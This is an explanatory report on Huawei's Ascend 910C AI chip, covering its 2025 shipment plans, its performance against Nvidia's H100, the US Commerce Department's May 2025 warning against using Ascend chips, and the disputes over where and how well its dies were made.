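# Huawei's mass shipments of the Ascend 910C AI chip in 2025

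## The chip and the Reuters report of April 2025

The Ascend 910C is an AI chip from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Data centres use such chips to train AI models and to run trained ones (inference). On 21 April 2025, Reuters reported that Huawei planned to begin mass shipments of the 910C to Chinese customers as early as May, and that some chips had already been shipped. Reuters did not give quantities or name the buyers.

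Much of the report's significance came from its timing. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in its quarterly results that on 9 April the US government had told the company it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The H20 was a reduced-performance AI chip designed to stay within earlier US export limits, and it was the main AI chip Nvidia could still legally sell in China. US officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. The licence requirement at first worked much like a ban. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

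Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their H20 orders since January, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous for its low-cost models, according to Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the 910C would now become the "hardware of choice" for Chinese model developers.

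| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 21 November 2024 | Huawei has sent out samples of the 910C and begun taking orders; it plans mass production for the first quarter of 2025 |
| 9 April 2025 | Washington tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China need a licence |
| 14 April | Washington tells Nvidia that the requirement will last indefinitely |
| 15 April | Nvidia discloses the requirement and expects a $5.5 billion charge |
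| 21 April | Reuters reports Huawei's shipment plan |
| May | Earliest start of mass shipments under that plan |
| 13 May | The US Commerce Department issues its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips |

Huawei had sent out samples of the 910C and was receiving orders almost five months before the H20 rule, so the rule enlarged the chip's market but did not prompt Huawei to make it. The plan for mass shipments also cannot have been a response to the Commerce Department's warning, which came three weeks after the Reuters story.

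### From wafer to finished chip

A chipmaker prints many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. AI processors need large dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the area of the processor die in the Ascend 910B, Huawei's earlier AI chip, as about 666 square millimetres. Roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

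Packaging joins dies and memory into a finished chip. The 910C holds two processor dies of the 910B type. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes two identical dies that share a package with eight stacks of memory and exchange data over a fast link. The paper calls the chip only "Ascend 910", but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), which covers the same 384-chip machine, identifies its processor as the 910C.

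The 910C uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor so that data travels only a short distance. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on software for the chip, lists 64 gigabytes of HBM and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each die, which makes 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second for the pair. Huawei therefore needs HBM as well as processor dies, and at least some of that memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

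SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, calls its 7-nanometre-class manufacturing process N+2. "Seven nanometres" refers to a generation of technology, and no part of the chip has to measure exactly that. US curbs have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so SMIC has to use an older type.

Some 910C dies come off the wafer faulty, and some packages fail even though their dies are good. CSIS's sources put the yield, or the share of output that works, at about 20 percent for SMIC's dies and about 75 percent for 910C packaging. At those rates, a wafer of 80 dies gives 16 good ones, enough for 8 packages, of which 6 work. People in the industry disagree about the 20 percent figure, but the example shows why a chip with two large dies uses up wafers so quickly.

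### Who told Reuters what

Four unnamed people contributed to the April story, but no claim in it came from all four. Reuters also used information that sources had given it earlier.

Two people "familiar with the matter" described the shipment plan and said that some chips had already shipped. That is respectable sourcing for Huawei's intentions, but there was reason for caution about whether the company would carry them out. *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*, Potkin's November 2024 Reuters story about the samples and orders, noted that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 of the older 910B that year and had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Some support for the claim about early shipments came in June 2025, when Zuo and colleagues published tests on 256 of the new chips in Huawei's own cloud. Hundreds of working chips evidently existed, but the tests fall far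 short of showing mass deliveries to outside customers.

One of those two people and a third person familiar with the design called the 910C an evolution of the older 910B, not a technological breakthrough. They said it combined two 910B processors in one package. This layout is the best-confirmed part of the story because Huawei's engineers later published it.

The two people who described the design also said that the 910C had double the computing power and memory capacity of the 910B. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, shows memory exactly doubling, from 64 to 128 gigabytes, and computing power rising by more. It lists 294.9 TFLOP/s (trillion arithmetic operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers, or FP16) for a 910B and 378.9 for each die of a 910C, or about 758 for the whole chip, some 2.6 times as much. Much of the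 increase beyond double comes from the 25 active computing cores on each 910C die, compared with 20 on the study's 910B. Huawei had cut the number of active cores when it moved from the original 910 to the 910B, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. "Double" is a fair round number, though the exact ratio depends on which version of the 910B is used for comparison.

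One of the Reuters sources and a fourth person said that at least some 910Cs used dies that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had made for a Chinese firm called Sophgo. For SMIC's role, Reuters relied on a single source from an earlier story, who had said that SMIC was making "some main components" on N+2 and that its yield was low. Reuters said it could not establish which companies would be the chip's main producers.

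Five months earlier, Potkin had reported more firmly that SMIC was making the 910C on N+2, with a yield of around 20 percent. That figure also came from one source, and Potkin did not specify whether it was the yield of dies or of packaged chips. By April, Reuters had narrowed its claim.

Many accounts kept the firmer version, that SMIC made the chip. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed reports that the 910C was "a fully in-house chip" from SMIC's N+2 line. A week after the Reuters story, Lim (2025) wrote in *China's Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia's turf* that US rules forced Huawei to rely on mainland chipmakers, and named only SMIC. Yet TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) had relayed the claim that TSMC handled most of the production. Citing the April story for the flat statement that SMIC made the 910C omits the story's word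 "some" and its report of TSMC dies, which Reuters attributed to two people, compared with one for SMIC's role.

In an early version of the story, carried by the South African site TechCentral, Huawei "did not immediately respond". In the updated version, it declined to comment on what it called speculation about the 910C's shipment plans and capabilities, but repeated that it had not used TSMC-made Sophgo chips.

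### The comparison with Nvidia's H100

The people who described the design also told Reuters that the 910C was comparable in performance to Nvidia's H100, which the US government barred from China in 2022. The accuracy of that comparison depends heavily on how performance is measured.

The specifications circulating that spring were 800 TFLOP/s at FP16 and 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. TrendForce got them from the website Wccftech, which drew on Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), another paper on Ascend software, gives the corresponding figures for the H100. Zuo and colleagues measured the speed of DeepSeek's R1 model running on 910Cs and compared the results with published ones for the H100.

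The remaining figure, 60 percent, is poorly documented. Qi, writing in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, traced it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt, which credited DeepSeek with finding that the 910C reached "up to 60 percent" of the H100's performance in "reasoning tasks". Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* uses "inference" instead of "reasoning"; Chinese has the same word for both. *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*, on the chip analysis site XPU.pub, states that the DeepSeek reports behind the number have since disappeared and that details of the test are unavailable.

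| Measure | 910C | H100 | 910C as share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 speed, figure in circulation in 2025 | 800 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 81% |
| Peak FP16 speed, from Xue and colleagues | 758 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 77% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 96% |
| DeepSeek's reported inference test | no figure | no figure | up to 60% |
| Reading prompts, DeepSeek-R1, from Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 tokens/s | 6,288 tokens/s | 90% |
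| Writing answers, DeepSeek-R1, from Zuo and colleagues | 1,943 tokens/s | 2,172 tokens/s | 89% |

A chip's peak speed assumes that its arithmetic units never wait for data, but they often do when running a language model. The model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Based on the specifications alone, the 910C should come closer to the H100 in writing than in reading. In Huawei's tests it did about equally well at both, which suggests that software and tuning mattered at least as much as the raw hardware.

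The comparison also depends on the number formats used. The H100 can compute with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) at twice its FP16 speed. The 910C has no dedicated FP8 hardware, so Huawei's engineers used 8-bit integers, with little loss of accuracy across 16 benchmarks. Their efficiency figures imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 910C, or 76 percent of the H100's peak of about 1,980. But a test that ran the H100 in FP8 and the 910C in FP16 would compare 1,980 with 800, or 40 percent. Without knowing which formats DeepSeek used, it is hard to say how good a result 60 percent was. XPU.pub considers it in line with the two chips' peak 16-bit speeds, but that is true only if the 910C's peak is well below 800 TFLOP/s, since 60 percent of the H100's would be about 590.

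Zuo and colleagues rewrote key software for the chip and spread the answer-writing stage across 160 chips on Huawei's own high-speed network. They took their H100 numbers from published results instead of running both chips side by side, and the H100 system handled larger batches of requests (128 against 96), which tends to raise throughput. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product at its best, and an ordinary customer in the spring of 2025 would probably have seen lower performance. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in for running the popular model-serving program vLLM on Huawei's chips, still offered only part of what vLLM does on Nvidia's. For inference, a range of 60 to 90 percent of an H100 per chip seems defensible, with the top of the range applying only to systems that Huawei had tuned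 itself.

The description of the 910C as "comparable" was weakest for training. A month before the Reuters story, CSIS noted that DeepSeek reportedly found Ascend chips unattractive for this work, and Tom's Hardware relayed criticism that Chinese processors were unreliable over long training runs. This had changed somewhat by 2026, when a Huawei-led team reported post-training a DeepSeek model of 1.6 trillion parameters on a cluster of at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

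## The US Commerce Department's warning of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, three weeks after the Reuters story, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The same day, BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing AI chip exports worldwide, and issued two other documents about the misuse and diversion of American AI chips.

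The warning, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), is three pages long. It explained how BIS would apply an existing rule to a class of Chinese chips, but created no new law.

### How the guidance works

General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules, forbids anyone to deal in an item the regulations cover while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Dealing includes buying, selling, ordering, financing, storing, transporting, servicing and using the item. A buyer can therefore break the rule without having taken part in the original violation, much as someone can commit an offence by knowingly buying stolen goods. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, as *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains.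 Lichtenbaum is a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration.

The prohibition applies to buyers of the 910C only if US rules cover the chip. BIS bases its claim that they do on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American software or technology, or with equipment derived from them. It considers Chinese-designed chips above a certain performance level "likely" to meet this test, whether they are made inside or outside China. The dispute over whether SMIC or TSMC made the 910C's dies therefore made little difference to the warning. BIS named neither company in the guidance, so the document is not evidence for either account.

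The performance level is that of export category 3A090, which covers the kind of powerful chips used in AI data centres. BIS presumes that General Prohibition 10 applies to any such chip from a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, so a newer chip such as Huawei's Ascend 950 would fall under the same presumption if it met that performance level.

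Someone must also have broken the rules while making or moving the chip. BIS lists three points at which a licence was probably necessary:

| Point in production | What probably needed a licence | In the case of the 910C |
|---|---|---|
| The design goes to the factory | Sending the design files, even from one Chinese company to another | Huawei sends its processor design to a chipmaker |
| The chip comes back | Sending the silicon from the factory to the designer or seller | The chipmaker delivers to Huawei |
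| A company on the Entity List takes part | Any transaction in the chip's development or production that involves certain listed companies | Huawei is on the list |

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sending them items covered by the export regulations requires a licence. BIS listed 69 Huawei entities in May 2019, another 46 affiliates that August and 38 more a year later, for a total of 153, according to Davis Polk (2020). The restrictions apply whatever role the listed company plays in a deal. In 2020 the Commerce Department also tightened Huawei's access to goods made abroad with US technology. Because Huawei both designs and sells the 910C, its listing is probably the hardest part of the argument for a buyer to overcome.

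Because BIS has publicly warned in the guidance that a violation is highly probable, a buyer can hardly claim not to have known. Under the guidance, a buyer can still check with its supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design and the return of the chip. But BIS had not granted such licences, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) adds that the usual licence exceptions do not help, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

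The possible penalties include imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, which can cut a company off from American goods and technology. Hamamoto (2026), in *Why “Using” Huawei Ascend 910B Can Violate U.S. Export Rules*, puts the maximum civil fine at about $360,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. By that rule, the fine on a $100 million order of Ascend servers could reach $200 million.

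The one exception is that BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out that individual chip's technical capabilities, for instance by destructive testing. A teardown firm can therefore buy a 910C and cut it open, but a cloud company that bought a few hundred to see how well they ran its models probably could not rely on the exception.

### "Anywhere in the world"

BIS's press release was blunter than the guidance it accompanied. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the department as saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. In the guidance, BIS wrote that using them "risks violating" the controls, and hedged nearly every step of its reasoning with "likely", "may" or "high probability".

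BIS then changed the press release. The current version of BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mentions only guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. It is still dated 13 May, so a reader today would not know the wording had changed. The change probably came on 16 May, when Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted an updated press release. The Japan Times later compared the two versions and confirmed that the department had removed "anywhere in the world".

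The edit mattered more for diplomacy than for law. It removed the flat assertion that every use is a violation, which the guidance had not supported anyway. BIS still claims worldwide reach, addressing the guidance to all persons and companies "in the United States and abroad".

### Buyers inside and outside China

The guidance formally applies to Chinese and non-Chinese customers alike, but its threat is far greater for those that need more from the United States.

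Suppose that a Chinese cloud company with little American business orders 1,000 910Cs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Ordering, buying and using the chips are all on the list of forbidden dealings, but US prosecutors would struggle to reach the company's managers or collect a fine. Losing export privileges would hurt less than it once did, since the US government already barred Nvidia's best chips from China and had just restricted the H20 as well. Giving up Ascend chips could leave the company short of computing power. It therefore has little reason to obey. A Chinese company with more at stake in America, such as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would have to be more careful.

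Suppose a data centre in Southeast Asia wants the same 1,000 chips. It already runs Nvidia processors and American software, and hopes to buy more of both. BIS could fine it or take away its export privileges. BIS could also put it on the Entity List for acting against US interests, even if it had broken no US law, a power Crowell likens to a secondary sanction (a penalty on outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party). The data centre would risk its main supply of computing power for 1,000 chips it could replace with Nvidia's.

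If the buyer's bank lent money for the servers, that would count as financing them. The Treasury, not BIS, has the power to shut a bank out of the dollar system, but US prosecutors can reach staff and assets at a bank's New York branch. The interest on one loan is unlikely to justify that risk. Freshfields also lists logistics companies, software developers and universities among those the guidance could affect, so a foreign buyer willing to take the risk itself might still find nobody to ship, finance or maintain its chips.

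For these reasons, the warning was a much bigger threat to Huawei's exports than to the domestic deliveries Reuters had described. It could still have had some domestic effect on Chinese companies with large foreign operations.

An episode in Malaysia fits this reasoning but does not prove it. On 19 May, a deputy minister announced that a national AI programme would run on Ascend chips. Her office later retracted the remarks (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. The retraction came within days of the guidance, and after David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, drew attention to the speech. But the deputy minister's office gave Lim no explanation, and there may never have been a firm deal.

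### China's objection

China's Commerce Ministry first responded on 15 May, when a spokesperson accused Washington of restricting Chinese chips on "trumped-up charges" and demanded that it correct its "wrong practices", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. After the US Commerce Department softened its press release, the ministry replied that the new wording left the measure's "discriminatory nature" unchanged, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). Beijing also complained that the warning undermined the trade talks in Geneva earlier that month, at which the United States had agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent.

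On 21 May the ministry raised a broader legal objection. It argued that the United States was breaching international law by using "presumed violations" as a pretext for a global ban on advanced Chinese chips, and was denying other countries the right to develop their own AI industries (RTHK, 2025). The presumption is a real weakness in the guidance, because BIS infers a violation from how advanced chips are generally made and does not document one for any particular Ascend.

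The ministry also warned that anyone who carried out the US measure, or helped to, might be liable under Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A multinational operating in both countries therefore risks American penalties if its Chinese subsidiary keeps its Ascend servers, and Chinese penalties if it removes them and cites the guidance. Beijing has since used its anti-sanctions laws in another field, issuing a blocking order in May 2026 against US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil (Xing, 2026, *Sanctions 2026*).

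### How lawyers read it

Most law firms told their clients to treat the guidance as a ban. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) concluded that any purchase or use of the named chips would violate General Prohibition 10. Crowell thought the guidance amounted to a prohibition for both Americans and foreigners, and O'Melveny advised companies to check whether they used Ascend chips and to get BIS authorisation before continuing. Freshfields compared it to an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to impose a licence requirement on a single company, but addressed to a whole industry. Client alerts tend to be cautious, and these readings are firmer than the text of the guidance, but a general counsel who reads them is unlikely to approve a purchase.

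The method was unusual, according to Lichtenbaum, because BIS had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 when a company confessed to an illegal export and then needed permission to do anything further with the goods. That changed in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US controls. The list put anyone who refuelled or repaired those aircraft on notice. Gibson Dunn's lawyers say it also alarmed insurers and lenders, and they consider that the chip guidance goes a step further. The list identified 73 planes, while the guidance puts a whole category of product under suspicion and treats mere use as a possible offence. BIS did not extend the warning to people who use AI models trained on Chinese chips.

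According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that a company could be liable for supplying any part that a third party would build into a server containing one of the chips, or for updating software that supports the chip's use. This goes further than the written guidance. He finds the legal basis unclear, because someone who sells a cooling fan for an Ascend server is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend chip. His doubt seems justified, because the rule's wording covers dealings in the item involved in the violation itself.

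### Enforcement and present status

No enforcement case over the use of an Ascend chip appears to have become public by early December 2026. Export cases often take years, so this is weak evidence that BIS has no interest in bringing one. The hard-drive maker Seagate, for example, settled with BIS for $300 million in April 2023 over sales to Huawei that had begun in 2020. Without a case, no court has examined the presumption, and BIS has not had to show that a particular 910C was made with American technology and without a licence.

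The guidance still seems to be in force. Hamamoto, in an article updated in October 2026, found that BIS had reworded its announcement but had not withdrawn the guidance. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, whose end BIS had announced on the same day as the Ascend warning. The warning still has its legal basis, however. In the guidance, BIS relies on the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and the new rule keeps that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

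Malaysia may be the first open test of the warning. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip was the 910C. No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), and none had publicly defied the guidance. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted that Malaysia had not yet announced a supplier. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival bid, according to a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg story, *Малайзія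 розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). The rival bid suggests that Washington did not expect the warning alone to keep Huawei out.

Malaysia has had more to lose from defiance since then. The November rule requires a licence for advanced US chips going there, except those for companies with American headquarters or parents. Malaysia responded by telling its data centres to comply with US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It also urged them to cut ties with seven companies that Washington had just put on the Entity List, according to Goh's *US AI chip blacklist* (2026). Both steps suggest that Malaysia would hesitate to risk its supply of American chips, though neither concerned Ascend chips.

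## Where the processor dies came from and how well SMIC could make them

Huawei's processor dies for the 910C came from TSMC and SMIC. TSMC had made a large stock by late 2024, on orders from Sophgo, and SMIC was making more in Shanghai. Engineers have opened Ascend chips and found TSMC dies inside, but most of what is known about SMIC's production comes from unnamed industry sources, who disagree about how many of its dies work.

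### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, could still place orders. Sophgo ordered a processor die that turned out to match the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Contract chipmakers have little idea where their wafers go after shipping them. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo.

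The trade became public in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a 910B processor made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

Accounts differ on what alerted TSMC. According to PhoneArena, TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department, matched the chip to Sophgo's design and stopped shipping to Sophgo. In TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024), TSMC reportedly contacted the US government after receiving an order for a chip that resembled the 910B. Both could be true, since TSMC would have checked its orders closely after hearing about the teardown. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC doesn't name Sophgo or Huawei and confirms only that it notified the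 US and Taiwanese authorities that October about one type of customer's chip that "might have been diverted to a restricted entity".

Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it, according to TrendForce. Huawei said that TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect. Leftover stock from before 2020 would not explain why the die in the 910B matched Sophgo's order, though it would otherwise be an innocent explanation for the die. Sophgo may have been truthful about its own dealings if another company passed the dies on. CSIS mentions several Huawei shell companies and cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

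Washington closed this route in two steps. On 11 November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of the 7-nanometre class or better to China. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Foundry Rule, which limits advanced chip production to a list of approved companies. CSIS thought the rule would probably shut Huawei out even if it used elaborate shell companies, though an approved designer might still be tempted to order for Huawei. Patel and colleagues reported a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another firm, but could not verify it.

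TSMC argues in its defence that a chipmaker often cannot check a design's performance itself and cannot see who ends up using the chip. BIS has since made the first part of that defence harder to use. Under a November 2026 rule, chipmakers may no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

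### How many dies TSMC made

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. A month later, in April 2025, Reuters published a higher figure from Lennart Heim of RAND, who estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). About a week later, Patel and colleagues gave a figure of 2.9 million.

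These figures are consistent, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. But they are not three independent counts. Heim commented on a draft of the CSIS study, and the two higher estimates are so close that they may share a basis.

The two estimates also imply similar numbers of 910Cs, despite differing by 900,000 dies. CSIS assumed that every die would go into a 910C and got 1 million chips. Patel and colleagues set aside 800,000 dies for the single-die 910B, which left 2.1 million, enough for 1.05 million 910Cs. Both calculations assume that all the dies worked and none were lost in packaging. With CSIS's packaging yield of 75 percent, the totals would fall to about 750,000 and 790,000 finished 910Cs, respectively.

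In *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Tom's Hardware accepted CSIS's account of the stockpiling but said that "several inaccuracies" about the chips had led to wrong conclusions. The teardown of the 910C later that year at least confirmed that Huawei could use TSMC's dies in the new chip.

### The $1 billion penalty

In April 2025 two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that the Commerce Department had taken no official action. In such cases, the department usually starts by sending a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company then has 30 days to respond. Several outlets overstated the Reuters report. Patel and colleagues,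 for example, wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion".

The figure makes sense because the legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion on $500 million of wafers. A fine that size would still have been unusually large. Seagate's settlement was $300 million for more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

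No fine against TSMC or settlement with it appears to have become public by early December 2026. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally sending machines to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The highest was Seagate's, so BIS cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion by then. In its annual report, also from early 2026, TSMC wrote that it was still answering the authorities' requests for information, and the only material legal proceeding it listed was a patent dispute. The investigation may still end in a large penalty. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of its shipments, and TSMC warns its shareholders that it could be found in violation.

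### What the teardowns found

The 2024 teardown examined the older 910B. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and released its first analyses to subscribers. The main result became public on 3 October. According to Bloomberg Government, TSMC had made the processor dies in multiple samples of the chip. TechInsights also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in two different samples, both of an older generation called HBM2E.

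This is the best evidence on the origin of the dies because it does not depend on anyone's account of what happened inside Huawei. It supports the two people who told Reuters in April that at least some 910Cs contained TSMC dies. It is very hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that it had not used the TSMC chips made for Sophgo.

A handful of samples can't show what share of all 910Cs had TSMC dies. If SMIC had supplied the dies for half of them, three chips picked at random would still all contain TSMC dies one time in eight. TechInsights, a Canadian laboratory, also has to take whatever chips it can get, and chips bought together may come from the same production run. Any 910C that had reached it by August came from the first months of mass shipments, when Huawei still had TSMC dies in stock.

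Patel and colleagues went further in April 2025, writing that TSMC had made the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs. They said that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both chips and had found TSMC dies in every one. The same result from several buyers is stronger evidence than one laboratory's purchases. But mass shipments of the 910C had not begun when they wrote, so their finding is weak evidence about chips that Huawei assembled later in the year. It also doesn't prove that SMIC made no dies, and Patel and colleagues accepted that SMIC could make them.

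### The dispute over SMIC's yield

On 24 February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the yield of SMIC's AI chips had risen to about 40 percent, double the figure Reuters' source had given in late 2024. CSIS asked its own industry sources about the report, and they said the yield was still 20 percent.

CSIS suggested that the two sides might be counting different sets of dies. The 20 percent figure includes only dies with no defect that affects performance. The Financial Times' sources may also have counted dies that work but with reduced performance.

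This is plausible because an AI processor consists largely of identical computing cores, and its maker can switch off a faulty core and still sell the processor. How many working cores a die needs to count as "good" is therefore partly a commercial decision. If the 910B and 910C dies differ only in their number of active cores (20 and 25 in Xue and colleagues' study), a die with 22 working cores could be used in a 910B but not in a 910C. According to CSIS, however, Huawei's customers had little interest in degraded chips.

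The large size of the die helps explain why both figures are low. Tiny flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. If 130 flaws were scattered over a wafer that holds 80 Ascend dies, about 16 dies would have none, for a yield of 20 percent. If the same wafer were cut into 480 dies, each a sixth of the size, about 365 would have none, for a yield of 76 percent.

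According to CSIS, about 41.5 percent of the large processor dies that TSMC made for Nvidia on its 7-nanometre process in 2020 were free of defects, while Apple's A12 phone chip, made on the same process with roughly a tenth of the area, had a yield above 90 percent. With as many defects per unit area as Nvidia's dies, a die the size of the Ascend's would have had a yield of about 49 percent. At a 40 percent yield, SMIC would have been fairly close to TSMC's level of five years earlier, but at 20 percent it was far behind.

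SMIC's phone chips allow a rough check, though the calculation is not CSIS's own. CSIS puts their yield at 50 to 70 percent, and the processor in Huawei's Mate phones has about a sixth of the Ascend die's area. An Ascend die is therefore like six phone chips in one piece, all of which must be clean. If flaws fall independently, its yield is the phone chip's yield multiplied by itself six times over:

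- At a phone-chip yield of 50 percent, 0.5⁶ is about 0.02, or 2 percent.
- At 70 percent, 0.7⁶ is about 0.12, or 12 percent.

In practice, flaws tend to cluster, which helps large dies because several flaws on one die spoil only that die. For the same phone-chip yields, a standard formula that assumes strong clustering gives an Ascend die yield of 14 to 28 percent. For the Ascend die to yield 40 percent, the phone chip would have to yield at least 80 percent with strong clustering, or 86 percent without it.

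The check therefore favours 20 percent as the share of fully working dies, and even that looks slightly high. It doesn't rule out 40 percent as the share Huawei could have sold in some form, because the formulas don't account for switching off bad cores. The phone-chip range is also only an estimate. For the 910C in early 2025, 20 percent seems the better figure.

### SMIC's capacity and the number of chips per wafer

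SMIC was making about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month in early 2025 and wanted to reach 50,000 by the end of the year, according to CSIS. All of them came from its SN2 plant in Shanghai. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year, but described expansion in Shenzhen and Beijing as well as Shanghai.

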